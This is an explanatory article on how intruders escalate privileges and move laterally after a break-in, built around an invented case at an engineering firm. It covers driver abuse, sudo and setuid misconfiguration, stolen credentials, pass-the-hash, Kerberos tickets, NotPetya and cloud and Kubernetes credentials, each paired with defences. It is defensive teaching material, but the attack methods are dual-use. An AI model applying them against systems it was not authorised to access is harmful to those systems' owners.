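# Privilege escalation and lateral movement: how intruders expand from a foothold, and how to contain them

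## What a foothold is and how computers decide who may do what

Privilege escalation means gaining rights on a computer system that its owner did not intend to grant. Lateral movement means using access to one machine or account to gain access to another. Both happen after a break-in. Intruders usually start with a minor account or a neglected machine that holds little worth stealing, and the harm depends on how far they can get from there.

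A foothold is an intruder's first working access to a system, usually with few rights. Suppose Marta, who works in purchasing at an engineering firm, gets an email that seems to come from the IT department. It leads her to a counterfeit login page, where she types in her password. The firm lets staff use their office computers from home, so that evening an intruder signs in as Marta. The intruder can now reach her mailbox, the purchasing department's shared folder and the programs on her computer. But the intruder wants the payroll database, which holds everyone's salary and bank details, and the server denies access to it.

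That refusal depends on two checks. Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization establishes what that party may do. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial, Saltzer and Schroeder call the party a principal, meaning an entity to which a system grants rights. A principal can be a person, a program, a machine or, nowadays, an AI agent, which is a language model that acts through tools and credentials. A credential is what the principal presents to prove its identity, such as a password or a key. Saltzer and Schroeder picture a wall around every object worth protecting, with a door and a guard who admits a visitor holding something that matches what the guard knows.

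Marta's password is such a match, and it matches just as well when an intruder types it. Authentication then works as designed but identifies the intruder as Marta, so only authorization can keep the intruder out of the payroll.

A system can record authorization with the object, in an access control list of the principals that may use it, or with the principal, as an unforgeable ticket for each object the principal may use. With tickets, the guard admits whoever presents one. Systems issue tokens after login so that users don't have to type a password at every step, and these tokens often work like tickets. A token grants specific rights, usually for a limited time, to anyone who has a copy, unless the system ties it to a particular device.

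Marta's name is not on the payroll database's access list, but her account may still offer a way in, because anyone allowed to change the list can give themselves access. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of a man called O'Hara and a file X. To find out whether O'Hara could get at the file, one checks whether he has access to it, then whether he may change the list of people who have access, then whether he may change the list of people who may change that list, and so on.

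### Accounts, the kernel and containers

An ordinary account like Marta's can run programs and change its owner's files. An administrator account can install software, change settings for everyone and, on most systems, access any user's files. The most powerful account on Linux is root. Windows runs many of its own functions under an account called SYSTEM, which has powers that even administrators do not use day to day.

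The kernel is the core of the operating system. It controls the hardware, shares out memory among programs and enforces the boundaries between them. It can do this because the processor distinguishes the kernel from ordinary programs. In the simple machine that Saltzer and Schroeder describe, one register fixes the stretch of memory that the running program can touch, and a single bit records whether that program is privileged. A program cannot change the register when the bit is off, so it cannot reach past its own memory. Only the supervisor, their word for what is now called the kernel, runs with the bit on. Modern processors are more elaborate but keep this division, so an intruder whose code runs inside the kernel can change every boundary on the machine. Code can also be added to a kernel while it is running. MITRE, a non-profit American research organisation, notes in its material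 on escalation that kernels accept extra modules on demand, and that device drivers are one common kind.

A service account is an account for a program rather than a person, such as the program that makes the nightly backups or the one that runs the firm's website. These programs often start with the machine and run unattended. Their accounts can have wide rights for good reason, since a backup program has to be able to read the files it copies.

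Containers are another way to divide up a machine. A program in a container can see only its own files and running processes, but it shares the machine's kernel with the other containers. Sharing a kernel makes containers light and quick to start, but their isolation then depends on that one kernel and on the software that sets them up. A cluster is a group of machines, called nodes, that a firm manages together to run programs in containers; Kubernetes is the best-known software for this. An agent program on each node starts and stops the containers there. Programs in the cluster also have service accounts, and an administrator binds each account to a role that lists its rights. According to MITRE, intruders may tamper with a node's agent to gain rights on the underlying machine or, if they already have sufficient rights, write a new binding that gives an account a stronger role.

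### Vertical escalation, horizontal escalation and lateral movement

At the engineering firm, the intruder finds a badly configured program on Marta's computer and uses it to become that computer's administrator. This is vertical escalation, which means gaining more rights on the same system.

Suppose instead that the firm has a staff website where employees can open their own payslips, and that a fault in the site lets the intruder use Marta's login to open a colleague's. This is horizontal escalation, because the intruder has gained the rights of another user at the same level. If the fault works for every employee, the intruder can open their payslips in turn and collect most of what the payroll database holds without becoming an administrator.

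Lateral movement takes the intruder to a different machine or account. MITRE describes it as entering and controlling remote systems, often by passing through several systems and accounts on the way to the target. Intruders may install their own tools, or they may use legitimate credentials with the operating system's built-in tools, which can be harder to notice. Lateral movement can overlap with privilege escalation. For example, signing in to a colleague's account with their stolen password is both lateral movement and horizontal escalation. Which label an investigator uses matters little, as long as the report makes clear which boundary failed.

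In practice the steps alternate, because each kind of gain makes the other possible. Here is the rest of the invented case:

1. As administrator of Marta's computer, the intruder can read things that Marta cannot. Among them is a credential left behind by a support technician who repaired the machine last week.
2. The technician's account can sign in to the firm's file server, so the intruder moves there. On the server the technician is an ordinary user.
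3. A second vertical escalation makes the intruder administrator of the file server, and with that comes the credential of the service account that runs the backups.
4. The backup account may read the payroll database, because somebody has to back it up.

Nobody at the firm gave Marta access to the payroll. A technician needed access to repair computers and check the file server, and a backup program needed access to read the database. Each grant made sense to the person who made it, but together they form an attack path, a chain of steps that are each possible with the access already held.

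The last step also shows that "elevated" is a loose term. MITRE's *Privilege Escalation* counts root, SYSTEM and local administrator accounts as elevated access, but it also includes ordinary user accounts that have access to a specific system or can perform a specific function. An intruder who wants salary data may find a payroll clerk's account more useful than root on a machine that stores nothing of interest.

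### Least privilege

The standard remedy, the principle of least privilege, is half a century old. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". It was one of eight design principles in their tutorial. According to *Security Design Principles* (2012), Saltzer had published a list of five a year before the tutorial, based on his experience with Multics, an early multi-user system whose builders put a good deal of effort into security.

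Their main argument was that if each part of a system can do little, a failure in one part does less damage. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that in 1975 nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws. Testers had tried to break into many different general-purpose systems, and every time they had shown that users could write programs to get at information they had no right to see. Saltzer and Schroeder also gave a second reason, which people quote less often. When someone misuses a privilege, investigators have to examine every program that holds it, so the search is shorter if fewer programs do.

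Their airline example shows how finely access rights can be divided. A reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the agent can supply. A boarding agent can also print the list of everyone booked on a flight. The airline may not want reservation agents to be able to print that list, so that a police request for it goes to the correct level of management instead of to whoever answers the telephone.

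Marta's firm could have applied the principle by giving the technician a repair account that worked only on staff computers, or by giving the payroll database its own backup account, with no credential on the file server. Either change would have broken this particular chain.

Firms struggle to limit people and programs to the rights they need, partly because nobody knows the minimum in advance. A program's needs vary with the data it handles. If an administrator grants too few rights, somebody's work stops that same day, but granting too many may cause no visible trouble for years. People also keep their old rights when they change jobs. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles more as warnings than as absolute rules. They treated a violation as a symptom of possible trouble and a reason to review the design.

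Operating systems can partly reduce this inconvenience by granting rights temporarily. On Windows, User Account Control can prompt for confirmation or an administrator's password before a program performs an administrative task. On Linux, the sudo command lets a listed user run particular commands with another account's rights. The aim is to avoid standing privilege, a right that a principal holds all the time, even when not using it. However, MITRE lists both mechanisms among the controls that intruders try to bypass or misuse.

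### The perimeter model

For many years firms put much of their security effort into the boundary between their own network and everybody else's. This perimeter model guards one entrance and trusts what is inside. It typically relies on a firewall, a gateway that passes some kinds of traffic and blocks the rest. Bill Cheswick was working with one at Bell Labs by 1987, according to USENIX's *Bill Cheswick on Firewalls* (2013), and in 1994 he and Steve Bellovin published the first book on the subject. By then the idea was nearly standard. Ranum (1992) wrote in *A Network Firewall* that connecting a private corporate network to the internet was "not acceptable without some form of secure gateway" between the two.

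This position was sensible at the time. Staff worked in the same building as the firm's data, on machines the firm owned, and the network had few outside connections. Inside there might be thousands of computers under dozens of administrators, and the few people responsible for the internet connection had neither the time nor the authority to secure them all. But they could secure one gateway and keep the software on it small enough to inspect.

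Cheswick acknowledged in *The Design of a Secure Internet Gateway* that the protection at AT&T's gateway had left the company's internal machines untested, "a sort of crunchy shell around a soft, chewy center". When the internet worm of 1988, a self-copying program, was spreading, AT&T turned out to have a second link to the outside that nobody was guarding. Only a few machines at the far end had information about the link, and their owners shut them down before the worm could cross, which Cheswick put down to luck. Had the worm infected the gateway itself, it could have gone on to the machines inside. The rules let the gateway open a mail connection to an inside machine, and they also let that machine open the second connection the worm needed, back out to the gateway.

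Since then, firms' staff and systems have spread beyond the office network. *Zero Trust Architecture*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points to remote staff, employees' own devices and cloud services that lie outside any network the firm owns. The guide's alternative is zero trust, a design in which each request is checked and none is trusted because of its network location. Marta's firm had a firewall, but it was meant to allow traffic to the remote-access service, and the intruder logged in through that service with a correct password.

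### MITRE's catalogue of intruder behaviour

Much of what defenders know about the steps after a break-in is recorded in ATT&CK, a public catalogue that MITRE maintains. MITRE first developed it for internal exercises, which it ran from 2010 on a live part of its own network, assuming that an intruder was already inside. The team playing the intruder and the team trying to catch it needed common names for what the intruder did. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) describes the resulting scheme. A tactic is the intruder's reason for an action, such as privilege escalation or lateral movement. A technique is the means, such as extracting stored credentials from an operating system, and a sub-technique is a more specific version of a technique. A procedure is what one group did on one occasion.

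A technique can serve several tactics. Changing an account's permissions may raise an intruder's rights or may only let them return later, so the catalogue lists it under both escalation and persistence. The tactics are not a fixed sequence that every intrusion follows, and MITRE revises them. It split the old category of defence evasion into one tactic for staying hidden and another for damaging the defences (*Updates*, April 2026).

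The first public version of MITRE's catalogue, in May 2015, held 96 techniques under 9 tactics and covered Windows. The October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) counts 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for business networks, which now include Linux, macOS and cloud services. Some of that growth reflects new behaviour by intruders, and some exists only because MITRE reorganised the whole catalogue around sub-techniques in 2020.

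The catalogue records behaviour without ranking it by danger, and Strom and colleagues contrast it with systems that score the severity of software flaws or calculate risk. They draw most entries from published reports of intrusions and some from researchers who attack systems to test them, and they acknowledge that the vast majority of incidents never become public. Reports about Linux and Mac systems are scarcer than reports about Windows. A technique with a long list of known users may be very common, or victims and security firms may just be more likely to notice it and write about it.

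For the same reason, a firm cannot assume it is safe because it has covered every entry in the catalogue. Strom and colleagues consider full coverage unrealistic, and many entries describe things that honest staff do all day. The catalogue lists looking up a computer's network settings because intruders do it to learn about the network they are in, but technicians also do it to fix a broken connection. The entry for the use of valid accounts covers both the intruder's login as Marta and Marta's own login the next morning.

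## How an intruder gains higher privileges on one machine

Twice in the engineering firm's case, the intruder started as an ordinary user of a machine and became its administrator. Intruders have four main ways to do this. They can exploit a flaw in software that has more rights than they do, misuse a feature designed to raise a user's rights, or find a credential that somebody left on the machine. If the foothold is inside a container, they can also try to escape to the host, the machine that runs the container.

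### Flaws in the kernel and other privileged software

An ordinary program has to ask the kernel to perform each disk or network operation, and it supplies details such as a file name, a length or the memory address where the result should go. Any program can send any values, so the kernel has to check them all. If the programmers forgot a check, the kernel might copy more data than it has room for. The excess overwrites adjacent kernel memory, and an intruder who knows what is stored there can choose data that changes it to their advantage.

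Kernel memory also records which account each program runs under. If the intruder changes a program's account from Marta to SYSTEM in that record, the access checks still run but treat the program as SYSTEM, so no file permission setting can stop it.

Memory errors make up a large share of the flaws that attackers use. They accounted for roughly 35% of the zero-days (flaws exploited before a fix was public) that Google tracked in 2025, according to *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026).

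The same danger exists in any program that runs as SYSTEM or root and accepts input from ordinary users. MITRE ATT&CK's *Exploitation for Privilege Escalation* (2017) lists more than forty groups, campaigns and pieces of software that have used such flaws. Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, used a then-undisclosed flaw in the Windows Task Scheduler. Some attacks take less skill. Whitefly, an espionage group, ran a freely available tool against a known flaw on unpatched computers.

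These exploits leave few traces. A failed attempt may crash the machine. A successful one may show up as a program that Marta started but now runs as SYSTEM, with no login or approval in between. On Linux, MITRE ATT&CK suggests watching for unusual access to the kernel's list of its own internal addresses, which an exploit may need but most programs don't. An intruder who controls the kernel can falsify the machine's records, so the machine should send copies elsewhere as events happen.

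The main remedy is to install the vendor's patch, but organisations are getting slower at it. According to Verizon's 2026 survey of data breaches, cited in *Security Stagflation*, an article from the non-profit Center for Internet Security, the median organisation faced roughly 50% more critical flaws than a year earlier. The average time to fix a flaw fully rose from 32 days to 43.

Some protections make a flaw harder to exploit even before it is fixed. Control-flow integrity, for example, checks that a running program jumps only to places in its code that its author intended. According to MITRE ATT&CK, many of these protections depend on the processor and the program, and may not work for the software that an intruder attacks.

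### Vulnerable drivers

A driver is software that lets the operating system control a device, such as a graphics card. Many Windows drivers run inside the kernel, so a flaw in one can be as serious as a flaw in the kernel itself. If Marta's computer already has a flawed driver that accepts requests from ordinary programs, the intruder can exploit it directly. If it doesn't, an intruder with enough rights can install one.

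Windows checks that each kernel driver carries a digital signature from an authority that Microsoft trusts, according to Microsoft's *The Windows Driver Policy*. A valid signature shows who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since, but the code can still contain mistakes. An intruder who cannot get a malicious driver signed can instead load an old driver from a reputable manufacturer and exploit a known flaw in it. Security staff call this "bring your own vulnerable driver". The manufacturer may have corrected the flaw years ago, but the old version still has its signature, and the victim doesn't need to own the device it was made for. The criminal group Scattered Spider used an Intel network diagnostics driver with a flaw catalogued in 2015.

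Loading a driver normally takes administrator rights, so Marta's account would not be enough. An intruder who already has those rights still benefits from loading one, because code in the kernel can disable security software that administrators cannot simply switch off. Cisco Talos' *Exploring vulnerable Windows drivers* lists going from administrator to kernel access among the three main uses of vulnerable drivers that its researchers found. In September 2024, an intruder brought six vulnerable drivers into the network of a customer of the security company CrowdStrike to get past CrowdStrike's monitoring program. CrowdStrike reports that it detected or blocked all six, though this is a vendor's account of its own product.

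An intruder who brings in a driver usually leaves a file on the disk, a new service that loads it and an event when it loads. eSecurity Planet's *BYOVD Turns Trusted Drivers Against Windows Security* recommends alerts for suspicious driver loads and new kernel services. Legitimate installers produce the same events, so defenders have to know which drivers and services belong on each machine. The spyware InvisiMole, for example, used the driver from a fan-control utility, which would look odd on a payroll server but not on a hobbyist's computer.

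Windows also has a blocklist of drivers with known flaws. The list has been on by default since the 2022 update of Windows 11, and Microsoft revises it with each major release, typically once or twice a year. Microsoft leaves some drivers off the built-in list while manufacturers move their customers to corrected versions, so the list it publishes for administrators to install is usually more complete. Microsoft prefers that firms use an allowlist, which permits only approved drivers.

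The blocklist has had worse gaps. The Stack's *Windows fails to update vulnerable driver blocklist for three years* reported that an investigator had found fully updated Windows 10 machines still using rules from December 2019. Microsoft had been revising its list, but Windows never downloaded the revisions.

Blocking a driver can also break software that depends on it. When Microsoft blocked a driver in April 2026 because of a flaw catalogued in 2023, it warned that some backup programs might no longer be able to open disk images (*April 2026 Windows security updates introduce protections to known vulnerable kernel drivers*, 2026). Microsoft and the US cybersecurity agency CISA (*Detect and Block Execution of Vulnerable Drivers*) both recommend first running a blocking policy in audit mode, which records what the policy would have blocked without blocking it.

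The April update also began to withdraw trust from a class of older drivers. Waxman (2026), in *Advancing Windows driver security*, describes a signing programme from the early 2000s in which outside companies issued the certificates and driver makers kept the signing keys, some of which were stolen. Microsoft ended the programme in 2021, and every certificate has since expired, but Windows still accepted the drivers in some cases.

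The new rule takes effect on a Windows 11 computer only after the computer has run for 100 hours and restarted three times. If it loads a driver that the rule would block, the count starts again and the computer stays unprotected. Microsoft also exempts some widely used drivers. The rule is based on who signed a driver, so an intruder can still exploit a previously unnoticed flaw in a properly certified one.

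### Features meant to raise privileges

Ordinary users sometimes need to do things that require more rights than they have. On Linux, for example, users can change their own passwords, but the file that stores password data belongs to root. The password program is therefore a setuid program, which runs with the rights of its owner, here root, instead of those of the person who starts it. While it runs, it could change anyone's entry, and only its code limits users to changing their own.

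Setuid works for a small program with one job, but if an administrator marks a text editor owned by root as setuid, every user can edit every file on the machine. A setuid program can also be unsafe because of what it relies on. For example, if it starts a helper program from a folder that ordinary users can write to, an intruder can put a different program there.

Sudo is more selective, since it works only for the users and commands on its list. Administrators usually go wrong by listing a command that can do more than they intended. Many editors and file viewers can start other programs, and if the editor or viewer runs as root, so do the programs it starts. A rule that lets a user run a certain script as root is just as dangerous if the user can edit the script. After a user enters a correct password, sudo also typically accepts further commands without one for a few minutes, so an intruder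 in the same session may be able to run commands without knowing the password.

On Windows, User Account Control limits even an administrator's programs to ordinary rights until the administrator approves a prompt. Marta is not an administrator, so on her computer the prompt would require a password that the intruder does not have. But some firms make staff administrators of their own computers to reduce help desk requests, and then the intruder only has to get around a yes-or-no prompt. By default, Windows skips this prompt for some of its own programs, so intruders look for one that reads a setting or loads a file that the user can change.

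The badly configured program on Marta's computer was a Windows service, a program that runs in the background, installed with, say, the firm's label printer. It ran as SYSTEM each time the computer started, and its installer had let every user change its settings. The intruder changed the setting that specifies which program file to run, then waited for a restart. This was not a bug in Windows, so no update from Microsoft would have fixed it.

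These methods leave better records than a kernel exploit does. Sudo normally logs each command and the user who ran it. Administrators can search a disk for setuid programs and compare the list with last month's, and Windows can record changes to a service's settings if that logging is enabled. A program that gains administrator rights without a prompt is also suspicious, particularly if an email attachment started it.

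To prevent such mistakes, administrators can list everything that runs as root or SYSTEM and check who can change each program, its settings and the files it loads. They can also remove the setuid bit from programs that don't need it, limit sudo rules to commands that do one thing, and use a separate account for administrative work.

### Credentials left on the machine

A script that copies a database every night needs a way to log in, and the quickest way to provide one is to type the password into the script. Passwords also end up in configuration files, command histories and the files technicians use to set up new computers. If one of these passwords belongs to the local administrator and the intruder controls an account that can read the file, the intruder can sign in as the administrator. The file's permissions allow more people to read the password than were meant to use it, and the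 login check accepts the password from any of them.

Credentials in memory are harder to reach because reading that memory usually takes administrator rights. Windows keeps some credentials there after a user signs in, so that the user does not have to retype a password for every file server. On Marta's computer, the intruder found the technician's credential only after taking over the label printer's service. A credential from one machine often works on others, which makes it useful for lateral movement.

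Reading a file usually leaves no record unless the owner has turned on auditing for that file. A later login with credentials stolen from the file is recorded, but it looks like any other login by that account. Security software is more likely to detect credential theft from memory, because few legitimate programs need to read the memory of the process that handles logins.

The firm has to change the password as well as delete it from the script, since older copies may survive in backups. It can then keep the new password in a secrets store, a service that gives credentials to approved programs and can often issue tokens that expire within hours. Windows can also keep login secrets where even its own kernel cannot read them. But a program must still be able to get the credential it needs, so an intruder who takes over the backup program can do whatever that program's credential allows.

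### From a container to its host

Containers share the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw that lets Marta's account become root on an ordinary Linux machine may also let a program escape its container. MITRE ATT&CK gives Dirty Pipe, a Linux kernel flaw from 2022, as an example. The software that starts containers can also have flaws, and Hildegard, malware that attacked Kubernetes clusters, exploited one.

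A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware. The hypervisor is the software that provides this hardware and keeps virtual machines apart. An intruder who takes over a virtual machine's kernel controls that machine but still needs a way through the hypervisor. The hypervisor usually has less code to attack than a full kernel. However, virtual machines use more memory and start more slowly than containers.

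Hypervisors have flaws too, and in 2017 contestants at Pwn2Own, a hacking competition, won $105,000 for breaking out of a virtual machine. An intruder may find it easier to attack the system that administrators use to manage the virtual machines. *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026), from Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, describes intruders who copied virtual disks from storage and extracted the data without logging in to the machines. Hypervisors often cannot run standard security software, so this copying may raise no alert.

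Administrators sometimes remove most of a container's isolation by starting it as "privileged", typically because it holds a monitoring or networking tool that has to work on the host. The container's root user then has almost all the powers of root on the host, including access to the disks and, in many set-ups, the ability to load code into the kernel. An intruder who becomes root in such a container can take over the host without exploiting a flaw. Giving a container access to the host's file system, or control of the software that starts containers, can have the same effect.

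Someone has to request a privileged container, so the cluster can record or refuse the request. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a MITRE research group, lists an automatic check on Amazon's cloud that finds containers with privileged settings or direct use of the host's network. After an escape, defenders may see a process from a container opening the host's files.

Other precautions limit the damage if an intruder takes over a container. Programs inside it can run as an ordinary user, and Linux can treat the container's root as an ordinary account on the host. The container still shares the host's kernel, so firms that run programs for customers who do not trust each other often put each customer in a separate virtual machine.

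### Privilege separation and the limits of each remedy

Programs can also follow the principle of least privilege. In privilege separation, the programmer splits a program in two. The larger part handles input from outside and has few rights. The smaller part keeps the rights and performs only a short list of operations when the larger part requests them. OpenSSH, a widely used program for remote login, works this way. The part that handles data from anyone who has not yet logged in has almost no rights, so an intruder who takes it over gains little. Because the privileged part is small, programmers can also check it more thoroughly.

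Web browsers take the idea further by confining the code that displays pages to a sandbox, a process with very few rights. Charrier and colleagues looked at the sandbox escapes discovered in 2025 and found that all of them exploited parts of the operating system or the hardware, rather than a general weakness in the browser's own sandbox. In one escape from Chrome on Windows, the sandboxed process could send a message containing a special value that the software did not check properly. The attacker used this value to get code into processes with more rights.

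Each remedy therefore covers only part of the problem:

| Remedy | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Installing updates | Flaws that the maker has fixed | Zero-days, bad settings, stored credentials |
| Blocking vulnerable drivers | Known bad drivers, even with valid signatures | Drivers with unreported flaws, and those the list omits |
| Careful configuration | Loose sudo rules, needless setuid programs, services that users can alter, privileged containers | Flaws in the kernel |
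| Removing stored credentials | Theft from scripts and files | Credentials that a running program needs |
| Privilege separation | Most of the harm from a flaw in the exposed part | Flaws in the privileged part or the kernel |
| Virtual machines | Kernel flaws that would let a container reach the host | Flaws in the hypervisor, stolen access to its management system |

Scanning for missing updates, like installing them, does not protect against zero-days or flaws that have no fix. For this reason, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense rates Amazon's vulnerability scanner as only partial protection against privilege escalation exploits.

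### How often intruders use each route

Recent figures suggest that most privilege escalation does not require a software flaw. According to CIS's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, 83% of the privilege escalation incidents in Verizon's survey did not involve exploiting one. CIS attributes this to bad configuration, excessive permissions and misuse of credentials. CIS publishes configuration guides, so it has an interest in that explanation. The 83% figure also does not show how many incidents were due to each cause.

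Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) breaks down what its investigators saw in 2025 by technique:

| Technique | How often Mandiant saw it |
|---|---|
| Extracting credentials from the operating system | 13.6% |
| Finding credentials stored without protection | 10.4% |
| Using a Windows service with weak permissions on its settings | 6.8% |
| Exploiting a flaw to gain privileges | 1.0% |
| Misusing User Account Control, sudo, setuid and similar controls | 1.0% |

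One intrusion can involve several of these techniques, so the percentages cannot be added together. They are also not comparable with Verizon's 83%, which is a share of escalation incidents alone. They can still be compared with each other, and service settings like those on Marta's computer came up nearly seven times as often as exploits for gaining privileges. Intruders often use exploits to get in, however, and did so in 32% of the investigations where Mandiant could identify the first step.

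Zero-days are rarer, but Charrier and colleagues still counted 90 in 2025, up from 78 in 2024. Of these, 39 were in desktop or mobile operating systems. Gaining privileges was the second most common use, after running code remotely. The count is of flaws rather than victims, and a single attack on a phone may need three or more flaws. For the first time, Google attributed more zero-days to companies that sell surveillance tools than to traditional state espionage groups.

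All these counts depend on what investigators notice. A password left in a script can be found afterwards, but a kernel exploit may leave no trace, so the 1.0% is probably too low. The figure is also low because the other methods are still easy. MITRE ATT&CK notes that an intruder may need an exploit on a properly configured machine. A firm that corrects its settings and secures its stored passwords will stop many intruders, and those who still get through are more likely to be using a kernel flaw.

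## How an intruder moves from one machine or account to the next

After taking over Marta's computer, the intruder still had no rights on the file server. They got in by copying the technician's credential from Marta's computer and presenting it to the file server. Most lateral movement works like this. A machine stores credentials for its own use, or receives them from the people and programs that sign in to it, and whoever controls that machine can copy them and use them elsewhere. Firms need to store credentials because otherwise staff would have to retype their passwords all day and programs could not log in unattended.

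Signing in to a computer can put the user's account at risk as well as the computer, because an intruder who controls the computer may be able to steal the user's credentials. Microsoft's guidance on lateral movement gives the example of an ordinary user who has administrator rights on a computer where a more powerful administrator is signed in. An intruder who takes over the ordinary user's account can use those rights to take the administrator's credentials too.

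The risk depends on the kind of login. Opening a shared folder over the network normally leaves no credential on the server that an intruder could reuse, but signing in at the keyboard or through Remote Desktop usually leaves one in memory. In this case the technician had also set up a nightly diagnostic task to run under their own account, so each run put the credential back in memory.

### Password hashes and NTLM

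A password hash is the output of a one-way function run on a password. The same password always gives the same hash, but nobody can run the function backwards to recover the password. Windows stores hashes so that it can check passwords without storing the passwords themselves.

An intruder who steals a hash can try to find the password by hashing millions of guesses and comparing the results. On networks that accept NTLM, an older Windows login protocol, there is no need to. Microsoft designed NTLM so that the password never crosses the network, and a login works as follows:

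1. Marta's computer asks the file server for access and gives her account name.
2. The server sends back a random number, called a challenge.
3. Marta's computer calculates a response from the challenge and her password hash.
4. The server passes the response to the domain controller, the machine that keeps the accounts for the whole network. The domain controller does the same calculation with its own copy of the hash, and the login succeeds if the results match.

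Someone listening on the network cannot replay the response later, because the next login will use a different challenge. But the calculation uses only the hash, so anyone who has the hash can produce a correct response without knowing the password. Security staff call this "pass the hash". A long password is harder to guess but does not prevent this attack, and NTLM has no step for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone.

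A domain controller has to store something to check logins against. In NTLM, this is a password hash, and anyone who has the hash can log in without the password. NCC Group's *Defending Your Directory* calls this "a fundamental flaw" in Windows authentication. Many networks still accept NTLM because older software depends on it.

Intruders have used this technique for more than a decade. MITRE ATT&CK's *Use Alternate Authentication Material* (2020) lists Night Dragon, a campaign the security company McAfee described in 2011, and the 2025 attacks on Poland with data-destroying malware, in which the intruders tried to reuse hashes to reach other systems.

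Pass the hash does the most damage when machines share a local administrator password. According to Microsoft, firms often set the same one on every machine when they install the operating system. The hash is also the same on every machine, so an intruder who copies it from one desktop can act as administrator on all of them. Giving each machine its own random password prevents this.

### Kerberos tickets

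Windows networks now use Kerberos by default, a protocol based on tickets. When Marta signs in, her computer proves to the domain controller that it has a key derived from her password, and receives a ticket-granting ticket. When she opens a shared folder, her computer presents this ticket to the domain controller, receives a service ticket for the file server, and shows that to the file server, all without asking for her password again.

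Both kinds of ticket stay in the computer's memory, and an intruder with administrator rights there can copy them to another machine and use them. How much the intruder gains depends on what they copied:

| Stolen item | Where it works | How long it works |
|---|---|---|
| Password hash | Anywhere that accepts NTLM logins from the account | Until the password changes |
| Ticket-granting ticket | Every Kerberos service the account may use | Ten hours by default, renewable for up to a week |
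| Service ticket | One service, such as file sharing on one server | Up to ten hours by default |

A ticket the domain controller has issued usually works until it expires, even if the user changes their password before then. If a firm resets a technician's password at noon, an intruder may therefore still be using, at three that afternoon, a ticket issued to the technician in the morning.

Intruders can also use a stolen hash to request a valid Kerberos ticket and then continue with that ticket, a technique MITRE ATT&CK calls "overpass the hash". Blocking NTLM therefore does not make a stolen hash useless.

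Pass the hash can leave a record of an account logging in over the network but no record of the user signing in anywhere with a password. However, NCC Group notes that legitimate service account logins produce the same pattern.

### Why the intruder's logins look like remote administration

Windows lets an administrator remotely copy files to another machine, start programs on it, change its settings or open its desktop, because a firm with hundreds of computers cannot send someone to every desk. An intruder with an administrator's credential can use the same functions. If the technician had been an administrator of the file server, the intruder could have taken over the server without a second escalation.

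The file server records that the technician's account logged in and perhaps that it started a program. The record would look much the same if the technician had installed an update. The intruder may not need any malicious software on the server, so an antivirus program may find nothing. The firm also cannot ban the remote tools, because its own technicians need them.

An intruder's login differs from a legitimate one in its context, such as the machine it came from, the hour and the number of other machines the account visited. A login to the file server from the purchasing department's computer under a technician's name looks odd only to somebody who knows where technicians normally work. Connections between two staff desktops are easier to judge, since most desktop programs only make connections and have no reason to accept them. Microsoft recommends blocking incoming connections to desktops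 by default and says firms often overlook this.

### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017, malware later called NotPetya began to spread from Ukraine. It encrypted files and demanded payment, like ordinary ransomware, but it could also copy itself from machine to machine. Microsoft (2017) traced some of the first infections to the updater for MEDoc, a Ukrainian tax accounting package. MEDoc's customers had good reason to let the updater install software.

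Inside a firm, the malware relied mainly on the trust between machines. It used the account it was already running under and, if it had enough rights, copied credentials from memory. It also looked for saved Remote Desktop passwords. It then searched the network for other machines and copied itself to them through Windows file sharing. It started the copies with PsExec, a legitimate Microsoft tool for remote administration, or with a management function built into Windows. If it was running on a domain controller, it requested a list of the firm's networks and the machines on them.

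The malware could also spread without credentials, using two exploits for flaws in Windows file sharing. Microsoft had released a fix for both on 14 March, fifteen weeks earlier. According to Gofman (2017), a Microsoft researcher, the malware tried the exploits on a machine only if the other methods had failed.

A firm could therefore install the March update on every computer and still lose most of them, because the update closed the two flaws but did not change which accounts each machine accepted. One infected computer was enough to put a network at risk. Microsoft pointed out that people often worked in accounts with administrator rights and had sessions open on several machines, so a credential from one machine was likely to give the same access on others.

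In Gofman's laboratory tests, the malware could have used more credentials, but it tried only the account it was running under and one other, which seemed to be the last one in memory.

Microsoft reported that more than 12,500 machines in Ukraine had encountered the malware, and that infections had also occurred in 64 other countries. These figures are from the first day and cover only what Microsoft could observe.

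### Machine roles in the cloud

A program on a rented cloud machine often has to use the provider's other services, for example to read invoices from online storage. Cloud providers let the administrator assign a role, with its list of rights, to the machine itself, so that nobody has to leave a password there. The provider runs a metadata service at an address that programs can reach only from that machine. A program requests the role's credentials from this service and requests new ones as needed, since they typically expire within hours.

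The metadata service normally checks which machine a request comes from, but not which program or user on that machine sent it, so an intruder with an ordinary account on the machine can often get the same credentials as the invoice program.

An intruder can sometimes get the role's credentials without running code on the machine. Suppose the machine hosts a website that fetches any link a visitor enters, to show a preview. If the site does not check the links, a visitor may be able to make it fetch the credentials and display them. The website is then a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own rights for someone who lacks them.

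Short lifetimes limit what an intruder can do with copied credentials, but an intruder who still controls the machine can request new ones when the old ones expire. Copied credentials often work from other places too. The provider's logs can show the address each request came from, so use of a machine's role from somewhere else is a strong sign of theft.

With these credentials, an intruder can reach another machine without connecting to it directly. Administrators control cloud machines through the provider's management interface, which accepts requests from anyone whose credentials carry the necessary rights. If the invoice program's role is also allowed to run commands on other machines, the intruder can send those commands through the provider, even if a firewall blocks all traffic between the machines.

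### Service accounts in a cluster

By default, Kubernetes puts a service account token in every container, even if the program there doesn't need one. The program can present the token to the cluster's API server, which handles requests such as starting containers and reading settings. An intruder in the container can read the token and make the same requests.

The damage depends on the role bound to the account. If the account has few rights, the token may reveal little more than the cluster's version. If the account can read the secrets stored in the cluster, the intruder may find passwords for databases and outside services. If the account can start containers, the intruder may be able to start a privileged one on another node and take over that node, unless the cluster blocks privileged containers.

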